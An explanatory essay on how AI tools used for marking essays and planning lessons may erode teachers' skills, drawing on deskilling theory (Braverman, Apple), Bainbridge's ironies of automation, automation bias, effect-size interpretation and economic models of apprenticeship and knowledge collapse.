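# Deskilling and the loss of expertise when professional work is automated: the case of teaching and grading

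## What deskilling means and how AI has entered teaching

Deskilling is the decline of a skill that a person already had, after a tool takes over the task that exercised it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, trace the idea to Harry Braverman, who in 1974 described how work was breaking up into standardised tasks that needed less expertise. Researchers now apply the term to doctors, programmers and accountants who work with AI, and to teachers, whose software can draft a lesson plan or mark an essay in seconds. Teachers have good reason to want the time back. But marking and planning may also help teachers stay good at teaching, and if so, handing these tasks to software could weaken their teaching.

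An English teacher with four classes of thirty has 120 essays to grade when every pupil writes one. At ten minutes each, they take twenty hours. She reads each essay and works out why it went wrong. A paragraph may wander because the pupil misunderstood the play, or because he understood it but can't yet order an argument. She judges the essay against a standard, usually a rubric (a written list of criteria with marks attached) together with her memory of other essays at that level. She then chooses a comment to suit the pupil, who may need to hear about one fault rather than six. After about forty essays, she may realise that half a class has misread the same scene and change her lesson plan.

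A tool that proposes a mark takes over the judging from the teacher. If she reads only the tool's summary of each essay, it takes over the reading as well, and she may never find out that a student misread a scene.

### The terms, applied to the teacher

In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a learned behaviour, supported by knowledge, that lets someone carry out a task effectively. They distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and attention, which they expect to hold up better when people rely on AI. There would therefore be reason for concern if a teacher became worse at marking essays, even if she became no less intelligent.

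A teacher who has accepted AI marks for two years has been deskilled if the marks she gives without the tool are further from the standard than they used to be. Testing for this means measuring her unassisted performance, because her marks with the tool may be excellent while her own ability declines. It also requires knowing how well she marked before. Few studies have both measurements. Natali and colleagues call the decline gradual and often imperceptible, and point out that some of the skills most at risk, such as tacit knowledge and dealing with people, are also the hardest to quantify.

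Her new colleague, in his first year of teaching, has used the tool since his first day and has never marked a class set alone, so he has no marking skill to lose. His problem is never-skilling, which happens when a newcomer doesn't acquire a skill because a tool does the work through which people used to learn it. Natali and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition". *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary on training dentists, offers a usefully narrow definition of a never-skilled graduate as one who has progressed through training without competence that is independent of AI. This definition doesn't cover graduates who are merely bad at prompting. The commentary also places responsibility on the training programme that let the student through, and a school that gives a new teacher a marking tool and no practice could be responsible in the same way.

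Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite knowing enough to reject it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes two common forms, and both apply to marking. In an error of omission, a teacher misses a contradiction in an essay because the tool did not flag it. In an error of commission, she would have given the essay 16 out of 20 but enters 12 because the tool proposes it.

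A teacher whose skills are intact can still rely too much on AI when she is tired and has thirty essays left to grade. Over-reliance and deskilling may therefore need different remedies. Practice without the tool might restore a lost skill, while a tired expert may only need software that hides the proposed mark until she has chosen her own. Each problem could also make the other worse. In the medical literature that Natali and colleagues reviewed, some articles treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others as a consequence.

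Two further terms cover parts of the job that a mark hardly shows. Professional judgement is the ability to decide well in a particular case where rules do not settle the answer. For example, one of the 120 essays ignores the question but is the best thing the pupil has written all year. The rubric gives it a low mark, and the teacher decides whether to add a warning, a word of praise or an invitation to try again. Relational engagement is the attention, knowledge of the person and mutual trust that form part of the work. The teacher knows this boy nearly stopped writing in the autumn, and he knows that she reads what he hands in. This relationship could weaken even if every mark were accurate. The OECD, the intergovernmental body that runs a large international survey of teachers, describes marking as a form of dialogue and asks whether some pupils would make less effort if they realised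 that AI was doing it.

Deskilling also depends on how much of the task the tool takes over. In automation, the tool does the marking, and the teacher uploads the essays and releases the marks. In augmentation, she keeps working on the task, for instance by marking each essay first and rereading those where the tool's mark differs from hers. Much real use probably falls in between, as when she sees the proposed mark, skims the essay and agrees. Cash and colleagues expect skills to suffer mainly when people offload the relevant work entirely, and think that people who stay involved can limit the damage.

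### When a lost skill is not a loss

Nobody should mind if a teacher's mental arithmetic gets rusty because a spreadsheet adds up her marks. The economist Autor (2024) lists typesetting and spell-checking among the kinds of expertise that once commanded a premium and are now antiquated or automated. The philosopher Appiah, in *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, thinks most deskilling is benign in the long view. Some skills disappear with the equipment they were used for, as Morse code did with the telegraph, and others were drudgery. Sometimes a better skill replaces the old one. When spreadsheet programs arrived, accountants stopped adding up columns and spent more time on tax strategy and risk.

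A fall in unassisted performance therefore doesn't show whether anyone still needs the skill or whether something more useful has replaced it. In *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, Crowston and Bolici (2025) offer a model of what the replacement might be, in which a person working with an AI system can develop skill in prompting it, evaluating its output and editing the result. A teacher may be learning something by doing all three with AI feedback, but not by forwarding it unchanged.

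Crowston and Bolici also use "deskilling" to mean that the work left for people needs less skill than the original job did. If a chatbot lets a first-year teacher write comments as good as a veteran's, the job has been deskilled in this sense, even though neither teacher has lost any skill. Much of the evidence Crowston and Bolici collect is of this kind, showing that novices gain more from AI than experts do. It is easy to mistake this evidence about jobs for evidence that people are losing abilities.

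The accountants' example is only partly reassuring for teachers, because checking a mark takes the skill of marking. Nobody needs to be good at long addition to trust a spreadsheet, but a teacher has to be able to judge essays to see that the tool's 12 should have been a 16. Appiah makes the general point that working with a machine "presupposes competence". How far this applies depends on how reliable the tools are. If AI marks became as dependable as a calculator's sums, they would hardly need an expert to check them, and the case for marking by hand would have to rest on what the teacher learns about her pupils while doing it.

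Some valuable skills need to be kept by only a few people. Appiah gives the example of the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic celestial navigation for fear that an enemy might jam satellite signals. A few proficient sailors may be enough for a fleet. Schools could similarly keep a few markers who are expert at judging essays against a standard, and have them check the rest of the marking. But each teacher needs to know what their own class has misread, because they can't use that knowledge if only someone else has it.

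Philosophers have also tried to say which skills people should protect. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference abstract, draws on debates about the aims of education to argue for protecting what it calls fundamental skills. On this view, using a pocket calculator seems harmless, but relying on a language model for one's first academic essay does not. It is harder to say whether a teacher in their twentieth year of marking such essays could harmlessly rely on a language model to mark them.

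### The tools

AI was in schools long before most teachers noticed it. The OECD recounts that for years it ran in the background of grading systems and adaptive tests that ministries and schools had bought. Generative AI, which produces new text or images, came directly to pupils' phones and teachers' laptops after ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022. Ash and Senseman (2026) report in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* that six in ten US teachers use AI for work, and that most of the teachers they surveyed had no guidance on using it for grading and feedback.

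Most of these teachers use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An LLM has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and writes a reply to whatever the user types. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports that teachers in England rely mainly on these general-purpose chatbots, even though companies now sell versions built for schools. Teachers use them to plan lessons, write quizzes and test papers, rework texts for a lower reading age, and draft letters to parents and end-of-year reports.

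Using AI for feedback and grading is closer to the case of the 120 essays. A teacher can paste in an essay with the rubric and ask for comments, a mark or both. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms* (2026) describes a product built for this, a grading assistant that scores pupils' work against the teacher's own rubric and answer key and writes detailed feedback. Teachers differ over how much of this work to give to AI. *Relief or displacement?* (Dangol, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 teachers in a US school district. One called AI a great way to start on feedback, but insisted that teachers should edit the result and then grade the writing themselves. In another district, American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) found that teachers used AI more for planning and contact with parents than for grading, feedback or analysing pupils' work. If that pattern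 is common, teachers have been slower to give up the tasks at the centre of the deskilling argument.

An automated scoring engine, by contrast, is a program fitted to answers that people have already scored, so that it reproduces their scores. It need not be an LLM. Texas uses one on the written answers in its state exams. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), educators first agree on sample answers that exemplify each score. Human scorers then mark pupils' answers from a trial run of the question, and the engine is trained on those answers and marks to emulate a human scorer on that question. TechSpot's *Texas is replacing thousands of human exam scorers with AI* reports that the training set contained 3,000 responses, each of which had gone through two rounds of human scoring. In live use, the engine also calculates a confidence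 level that a person would give the same score. Low-confidence answers go to human scorers, as do unusual ones, such as those whose vocabulary doesn't overlap with the training answers.

A teacher can give an LLM an essay on any question and get back a mark and a paragraph of advice, whereas the Texas engine scores questions for which people have already marked a set of answers. In a state exam, the engine takes work from temporary scorers who never meet the pupils, while a chatbot takes it from the pupils' own teacher. Good agreement between an engine and human scorers shows that the marks are sound, but it is little evidence of whether a teacher who stops marking her own class's work knows less about the class.

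### Reading an effect size

Studies of pupils often report results in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out a set of scores is. Suppose that on some test the pupils of ordinary teachers average 60 marks, with an SD of 10, and the pupils of teachers who used an AI tool average 61. The effect is the difference divided by the spread:

(61 − 60) / 10 = 0.1 SD

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to ahead of about 54 in every 100. Dividing by the SD makes it possible to compare tests with different scales. If the scores had been more tightly bunched, with an SD of 5, the same single mark would have counted as 0.2.

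Whether an effect of 0.1 SD is large depends on the benchmark. By an old rule of thumb from the statistician Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but the rule comes mostly from social psychology experiments on American students. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, used randomised trials of education programmes instead. The median effect in those trials was 0.10 SD, as the Center for Global Development reports, and Kraft proposed calling effects under 0.05 small and those over 0.20 large. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% of the effects in such trials were below 0.05. Kraft's benchmarks suit standardised tests taken by pupils in real schools, but not a short quiz at the end of a laboratory session, where large effects are easier to get.

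### Which study answers which question

To find out whether a tool weakens a skill, researchers test the same people without it, once before it is introduced and again after they have used it for a while. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a comparison of this kind among Polish endoscopists, who found precancerous growths in fewer patients when working unaided after an AI tool was introduced. The English teacher could be tested in the same way by having her grade essays with agreed marks on her own, once before she gets the tool and again two years later. Other things also change in two years, so a decline in her grading might not be due to the tool.

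Randomised experiments can test whether people learn less when they work with AI. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, then test everyone without AI. Because the assignment is random, other differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap in their scores. But these studies tend to be short and to involve people learning something new, so their results apply more to a first-year teacher than to one who has marked for twenty years.

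Measuring automation bias requires a different experiment. Researchers give teachers essays with deliberately wrong AI marks and count how many of those marks the teachers correct. A second group of teachers should mark the same essays without seeing any AI marks. Otherwise, researchers can't distinguish teachers who deferred to the AI from those who would have marked the essays wrongly anyway.

None of this shows whether pupils suffer. To find out, researchers run classroom trials in which they give the tool to some teachers or schools and not to others, then compare outcomes for their pupils, often in standard deviations (SDs). A trial can show good results even while the teachers' own skill is declining, because they still have the tool to compensate.

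Surveys, interviews and usage records cover what people hand over to AI and how they feel about it. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American cites, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. This doesn't show that any of them has lost skills, and because the decline tends to be gradual, the other 23% may not notice if they have.

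## Theory: how saving time on a task can weaken the skill behind it

### Managers who want less skill

In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that jobs lose skill because managers want them to. His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who founded "scientific management" around 1900. Taylor had noticed that machinists knew more about cutting metal than their bosses did, so the bosses couldn't tell how long a job should take. He spent years measuring cuts and turned the results into slide rules that a planning office could use to set the speed of every lathe, leaving the machinist to follow instructions.

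Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. It gives managers control, because a worker can set his own pace when only he knows how long a job takes. It also saves money, an argument Braverman took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. A craftsman who does a whole job earns craft wages even for the easy parts, so an employer who splits the job can give those parts to lower-paid workers.

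How a machine affects skill depends partly on how employers divide the work. Braverman discussed machine tools that follow a coded program, and he saw no practical reason why machinists shouldn't write the programs themselves. But employers mostly gave the programming to other staff and left machinists to load parts and watch. The job then needs less skill, although the machinists still have all of theirs. They lose it later through lack of practice, and new apprentices never learn to plan a cut.

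Sociologists disputed Braverman's argument over the next decade. Andrew Friedman (1977) pointed out that many employers, against Taylor's advice, give skilled workers a good deal of freedom because they need the workers' loyalty and initiative. Michael Burawoy worked in a Chicago machine shop and reported in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that the machinists still had enough freedom to make a game of beating their piecework quotas. Other critics thought Braverman romanticised the past. Craftsmen were a minority of nineteenth-century workers, and the jobs of servants and labourers involved little planning that employers could take away.

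The evidence on the workforce as a whole was probably the most damaging to his argument. Kenneth Spenner (1983) reviewed research on American jobs and found that studies of single trades often reported lost skill, while studies of the whole workforce showed little net change or a slight rise. Both findings can be true, since skilled occupations can grow while the work inside other occupations gets simpler.

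The motive Braverman describes also fits some professional work badly. A doctor or programmer who uses AI to get home earlier may have no manager trying to take her knowledge away, so any loss of skill would need another explanation.

### The operator who has to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes one way that skill can be lost without any such motive. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about industrial plants in which a computer controls the process and a person watches it. Designers automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

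Taking over from an automated system is hard because skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent long enough only monitoring the system may have become a beginner again. When he takes the controls and the readings start to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action. He also takes over only when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, even though his own skill has faded.

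An operator's knowledge fades as well. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that operators taught in a classroom without practice would understand little and remember less. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Decades later, this problem came to be called never-skilling.

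Watching an automated system is no easier. Experiments going back to 1950 found that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good basis for overruling it, a position Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

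Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. The most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, might therefore need the greatest investment in training. This conclusion holds only where a person must take over in an emergency. Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown for processes that can be stopped simply and cheaply, and in such a plant an operator's loss of skill does much less harm.

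### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how slowly a loss of skill might appear and when it would matter. The model is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that skill fades by a fixed share δ each month, and that every hour of practice adds λ points:

skill next month = (1 − δ) × skill now + λ × hours practised

Let δ be 0.1 and λ be 1. An insurance underwriter, who decides which applications to accept and at what price, has a skill of 100. She loses ten points a month and regains them with ten hours' practice, so she stays at 100. Then her company brings in software that assesses the applications, and her practice drops to four hours a month. Her skill falls to 94 after one month and to about 72 after six. It tends towards 40, where she loses four points a month and regains them with four hours' practice.

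A newcomer who starts from zero on four hours a month approaches the same 40 from below.

| Months | Expert cut to 4 hours | Newcomer on 10 hours | Newcomer on 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 94 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 72 | 47 | 19 |
| 12 | 57 | 72 | 29 |
| 24 | 45 | 92 | 37 |

After two years, the expert and the newcomer on four hours are only eight points apart, so a single test of their unassisted performance would reveal little about which of them had lost the skill and which had never had it.

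Not all skills fade at 10% a month. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) treats overlearning, or practice beyond first mastery, as a key influence on skill decay. A veteran's δ may therefore be much lower than a beginner's. With δ at 0.02 and λ at 0.2, ten hours a month still sustain a skill of 100, but the cut to four hours leaves the underwriter at 93 after six months. If nothing else changed, she would eventually end up near 40, but a half-year study could easily miss a decline as small as the initial one.

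Customers notice her skill only through the mistakes that reach them. If the software makes the first decision and she checks it, then

missed errors = AI error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose the software gets 5% of applications wrong. When she catches 80% of its errors, 1% of all applications go out wrong (0.05 × 0.2). If her skill fades and she catches only 40%, 3% go out wrong (0.05 × 0.6). Missed errors triple even though the software's error rate hasn't changed.

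But suppose she used to get 10% wrong when she worked alone with her full skill. Her customers are then still much better off than before the software arrived. They would be better off even if she approved everything unread, because the software's error rate is 5%.

She can decide separately whether to use the software and whether to keep up her skill. Suppose she handles 100 applications a month. Alone, she spent ten hours on them and made ten errors. With the software and a faded skill, she spends four hours and lets three errors through. To keep up her skill, she could still spend ten hours, deciding each application herself before looking at the software's decision, and let one error through. The extra six hours prevent two errors, so they are worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than three hours of her time. Preventing a slightly wrong premium is probably worth less than that,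 while preventing a missed cancer in medicine would be worth far more.

Deskilling does much more harm when the software is given cases it handles badly. If she catches 40% of its errors, more than 10% of applications go out wrong once the software errs more than one time in six (0.10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.17). She would then have done better working alone with her old skill, assuming she could still keep her own error rate at 10%. If she caught 80%, the software would have to be wrong more than half the time before working alone was better. When the software is unavailable, she has to work alone with a skill of 40, so customers can no longer expect her old error rate of 10%.

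Better software, however, reduces the need for checking. If the AI's error rate were 1%, its unchecked output would be as accurate as the older system's output after the practised underwriter had checked it. How long a checking skill is worth preserving therefore depends partly on how soon the tool will improve.

Economists have modelled this feedback formally. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) assume that people choose how hard to work, that effort builds their future skill, and that AI assistance reduces the effort they choose to make. More assistance raises output at any given skill level, but it also shifts people towards lower skill, so long-run productivity can fall. The underwriter's case is a crude example if her output is her skill plus whatever the tool adds. A tool worth 30 points immediately raises her output from 100 to 130, but it falls to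 70 once her skill has dropped to 40. With a tool worth 80 points, she would end at 120, permanently above her original 100.

Aouad and colleagues also study tools that sometimes fail. They prove that, under certain conditions, an AI system that gives better output when it works but fails just as often can lower average productivity. People put in less effort because they expect good help, so they are much less productive when the system fails. Whether a particular workplace meets those conditions has to be measured separately.

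### How juniors pay for their training

The newcomer in the table had four hours of practice because the software did the rest. In many professions, the work he no longer does was also what made a newcomer worth employing. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano explains this with an argument from Gary Becker, the economist who founded the modern study of training. Firms are reluctant to teach skills that workers can take to a competitor, so they have juniors do work that earns the firm money while they learn. A law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, so it recovers the cost of training her before she leaves. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm has less reason to hire her.

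Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. The junior has no money to pay for training and can't just promise to pay later, as Kellogg Insight (2026) explains, so the senior has an incentive to stretch the training out. AI reduces the value of the menial work the junior does in exchange for training, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive, which makes training more valuable. Rayo describes the outcome as a race between these two effects.

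In the model, the outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is what a trained graduate can produce with AI's help divided by what AI can produce alone. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), apprenticeships are at least as profitable as they were before AI. For example, if AI alone does legal work worth $100 an hour, the ratio is above this threshold when a qualified lawyer using AI produces more than about $272 an hour. Below the threshold, the senior has less knowledge left to sell and the training period shrinks. Further advances in AI could then end apprenticeship.

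A stripped-down calculation shows why *e* might appear. Let a fully trained person produce 1 a year, and let the junior work unpaid for T years. He stays only if his future earnings, discounted at an interest rate r, are worth at least what he could earn by leaving now. The senior therefore teaches him just slowly enough that, with t years still to go, he can produce *e*^(−rt). At the outset he produces *e*^(−rT). Discounted back to the start, each year of his work is worth that same amount to the senior, so the whole apprenticeship is worth

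T × *e*^(−rT)

A longer apprenticeship gives the senior more years of free work, but the junior has to start out less capable. The value to the senior is highest when the apprenticeship's length, T, equals 1/r, and the junior then starts out producing 1/*e* of what a graduate does. If AI can already do more than such a junior, the senior has to start him at a higher level and keep him for less time.

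Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, describes how expertise can suffer even if every junior keeps a job. People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Expert knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody can write it down fully, and novices acquire it by working beside someone who has it. In the basic version of the model, a novice ends up exactly as skilled as his mentor. Each expert needs several novices for the tasks that machines can't do, so the best experts each train several successors, their methods spread, and the economy grows.

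Ide then lets machines take over more of the novices' tasks. Output rises at once, partly because the machines do those tasks better. The best experts also need fewer novices, and the ones they no longer hire go to weaker experts, who can now produce too. But these novices learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves. Growth slows permanently, and output eventually falls below what it would have been without the new machines. Putting the values from Ide's charts into his formula gives an immediate rise in output of about 68% and a fall in growth per generation from about 30% to 10%. The economy falls behind in the third generation after the change.

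The novices would pay for a place with a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against knowledge that a lender can't inspect or seize. Their wages can't go below zero either, so they can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The top experts therefore ignore part of what training the novices would be worth to later generations. Ide proves that total welfare falls if people place enough weight on the future.

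Ide also says the result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough supervision time that they can run more projects and take on more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer. Their methods then spread faster. He thinks that early evidence points more towards displacement. He cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment didn't change. Other studies he cites are more mixed, including Danish work that found little measurable effect on earnings. None of this evidence tracks where the displaced juniors went next, so it can't show whether they ended up with worse mentors.

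### Who gains the time and who bears the loss

When a senior professional automates a junior's tasks, the senior saves time now, but the profession has fewer good experts later. Employers face a similar choice with their existing staff, because keeping them in practice slows the work and a competitor may then hire them.

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a profit-seeking firm whose AI system outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. The firm decides how closely to involve each worker. If workers can't change jobs, the firm involves the least skilled most, because they have the most room to improve and are the cheapest to bring up to a level at which they can usefully take over when the AI fails. If workers can change jobs, a firm that can't compete on pay may compete by offering work that builds skill. It may then favour its more skilled workers, because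 extra skill is worth most to them and the firm loses less output when they practise.

The labour market can therefore protect some expertise, but only if workers give enough weight to what a job will teach them. Singh and colleagues prove that when workers give this little weight, the firm invests less in their skill than it would if they couldn't leave, as Becker's argument predicts. Workers who see only the hours saved, and not the slow decline in skill shown in the table, would presumably give it little weight.

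In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) extend the idea of a gap between private and social interest to a whole society. People in their model need general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. The effort they put into their own case also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to repair her own system, but a clear public account of the fix would help many others. She gains almost nothing from helping them, so she ignores their benefit when she decides how much effort to make.

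AI that advises her on her particular case replaces some of that effort. Everyone who takes such advice is better off individually, but together they stop replenishing the general stock of knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes. The model also assumes that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a perfect description of the patient doesn't help a doctor who knows nothing about how the disease works.

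The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. The model's threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. If people respond less than this, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If they respond more, a society that starts with less general knowledge than a certain tipping point eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy every society ends up with no general knowledge, which is the "knowledge collapse" in the paper's title. Long-run welfare can therefore rise with AI accuracy at first and then fall.

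In its summary, the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, draws a drastic policy from this: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. A milder remedy is to improve how people pool what they discover, which in the model always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) accepts that people may underinvest in shared knowledge and cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But it objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, and that a cap on accuracy is politically infeasible. It also challenges the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge, which suits a system that only repackages what people have written but not one that makes discoveries. Acemoglu and colleagues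 relax this assumption in an extension where AI generates some new knowledge by itself. The stock of knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though AI can still discourage human effort.

Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model consists of identical cohorts that never overlap, so it has no older people who could pass on what they know. These cohorts also don't live long enough to lose a skill, so the model is of little use for understanding individual deskilling. The critical value of 4 depends on the equations that Acemoglu and colleagues chose. Their proof is good evidence that individually sensible choices could lead to such a trap, but it gives no estimate of how close any real profession is to one.

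### When automation makes the remaining work more expert

These arguments mostly concern the practice that automation takes away, while *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) examines the work that remains. It compares two American occupations transformed by computers. Accounting clerks lost routine bookkeeping and were left with more problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks that took some knowledge, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and were left with counting items and stocking shelves.

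David Autor and Neil Thompson predicted that automation would move an occupation's pay and employment in opposite directions. If the remaining work requires more expertise, fewer people qualify and they earn more; the reverse happens if it requires less. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks' pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

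The pattern holds across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson counted a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a field. Relative pay rose in occupations that lost inexpert tasks and fell in those that lost expert ones. In an MIT Sloan article, Thompson gives taxi driving as an example of losing expert tasks. Satellite navigation made knowledge of the streets much less valuable, which led to more drivers on lower wages.

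Braverman's theory fits the inventory clerks and the taxi drivers, but not the accounting clerks. Routine work was the expert part of the inventory clerks' job but the inexpert part of the accounting clerks', so we can't predict the effect of automating work from how routine it is. This may also help explain why studies of single trades disagreed with studies of the whole workforce in the debate over his book.

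Still, Autor and Thompson measured what jobs demand and pay. An accounting clerk in 2018 could have had a job that required more expertise than her predecessor's and been worse at bookkeeping when the computer was down. Their wage figures also don't show how she became an expert. If clerks used to learn by doing the simple bookkeeping, automating it raised the expertise the job required and removed the usual way of acquiring it. Bainbridge similarly argued that taking away the easy parts of an operator's task can make the difficult parts harder.

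There is more direct evidence that a tool can improve people's own skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. One possible reason is that students who spend less time on long division can spend more working out which calculation a problem needs.

The underwriter's skill could survive in the same way. Four hours a month would keep her skill at 100 if each hour taught her two and a half times as much as before. That might happen if the software handled the routine applications and sent her the difficult ones, and if she later found out which of her decisions had been wrong. It is much less likely if she spends the four hours approving decisions the software has already made.

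## Theory applied to teaching: what marking and planning do for the teacher

### Packaged lessons

In the early 1980s Michael Apple, an American scholar of the curriculum, applied Braverman's argument to schools. Publishers were selling schools kits that contained each lesson's goals, the materials, the questions to ask and the test at the end. A teacher who used one carried out someone else's plan, like Braverman's machinist following a coded program. Apple and Teitelbaum (1986) argued in *Are Teachers Losing Control of their Skills and Curriculum?* that control of both was passing to authorities outside the classroom.

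Abeo's *Are We Deskilling Our Teachers?* (2015), a blog post by a school coach, quotes Apple's claim, from a later book, that when teachers stop planning their own work, the skills it requires "atrophy and are forgotten". The skills he lists include setting goals, designing lessons and adapting them to pupils whose cultures and needs the teacher knows well.

Apple also argued that teaching had intensified. According to Stacey, Gavin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing teachers' workload or deskilling 'core' work?*, he meant that teachers had long hours, more to account for and too little support. In *Teachers and Texts* (1986) he linked this to deskilling. Overworked teachers have no time to plan, so they rely on packages, and the less they plan, the more they need the packages. This loop can occur even if no manager wants teachers to know less, so it fits professional work better than Braverman's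 original account.

Apple thought teachers gained skills as well as losing them, and described "a complex process of deskilling and reskilling" with contradictory effects. Some critics cited by Stacey and colleagues think the new skills offset much of the loss, and others object to applying Braverman literally to teachers. A teacher unobserved in a classroom can ignore a script far more easily than a machinist can ignore the speed of a lathe.

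Ready-made lessons can also be better than the ones they replace. Jackson and Makarin (2018) gave randomly chosen American maths teachers access to off-the-shelf lessons and online support in using them, which raised their pupils' scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. The pupils of weaker teachers gained the most. This is good evidence that such lessons can help pupils, but the experiment didn't test whether the teachers became better or worse at planning lessons themselves.

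*Are you on slide 8 yet*, a survey report on standardised curricula in England, found that teachers who didn't use them were more confident that they could teach well and motivate pupils. That fits Apple's thesis, but confident teachers may prefer schools that give them more autonomy, and confidence is not the same as skill. The two groups did not differ significantly in how they perceived their workload, which weakens the argument that standardised curricula save time.

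A lesson from a chatbot resembles these kits in some ways. If the English teacher types "a lesson on *Macbeth*, Act 1, for fourteen-year-olds" and teaches whatever comes back, the goals, order and questions all come from the software, and she practises planning no more than she would with a kit. But nobody forces the lesson on her. She can mention that half the class misread the witches' scene, reject the first version and rewrite the second. Apple's complaint about control therefore applies mainly where a school prescribes AI-made lessons, while his claim about atrophy applies wherever teachers stop thinking about the plan. Unlike a good kit, a chatbot's lesson has never been tried on a class.

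There is already a political dispute in New South Wales over whether lesson planning is expert work or a chore. The state's education department set out to cut "low-value" administrative tasks by 20%, partly through a central hub of curriculum resources, so that teachers would spend less time finding and adapting their own. Stacey and colleagues object that this treats lesson planning, a core part of teaching, as administration, when teachers had asked for more time to do it. The department reported that teachers had named curriculum resources and support as their top priority. Both accounts can be accurate, because a teacher may want more time to think about a lesson and less time searching for good worksheets.

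### Feedback as a process

*The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI* (Winstone, Gravett and colleagues, 2026, *Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*) makes the corresponding argument about marking. The paper is about universities and bases its argument on existing research and on values, without any new measurement of skill.

The paper builds on the definition of feedback in *Manifesto for feedback in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Winstone, Gravett and Noble, 2025). Researchers used to think of feedback as information that a teacher sends to a student. The *Manifesto* describes it instead as a process in which learners come across information, make sense of it and decide how to respond. The comment at the end of an essay is only one part of that process, and learners may use it in their next piece of work or decide, for good reasons, not to.

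An LLM can produce comments on student work in seconds. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics risk 'losing craft of feedback' if outsourced to AI* (2026), Winstone and colleagues regard systems that only generate comments as an outdated idea of feedback in new technology. But by their definition, a teacher who writes a careful paragraph that the student never reads has also delivered only a product. The definition counts against only sending comments, whoever wrote them. To show that the teacher should write them, Winstone and colleagues need further claims about what she contributes and gains by doing so.

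Winstone told Times Higher Education that feedback includes conversations in class and in the corridor, and thinking about the person who will read the comments. She doubts that AI could ever reproduce this, because it depends on a psychological connection. Most of those conversations could continue if software drafted the comments, but a lecturer who hadn't read the essay would have less to talk about.

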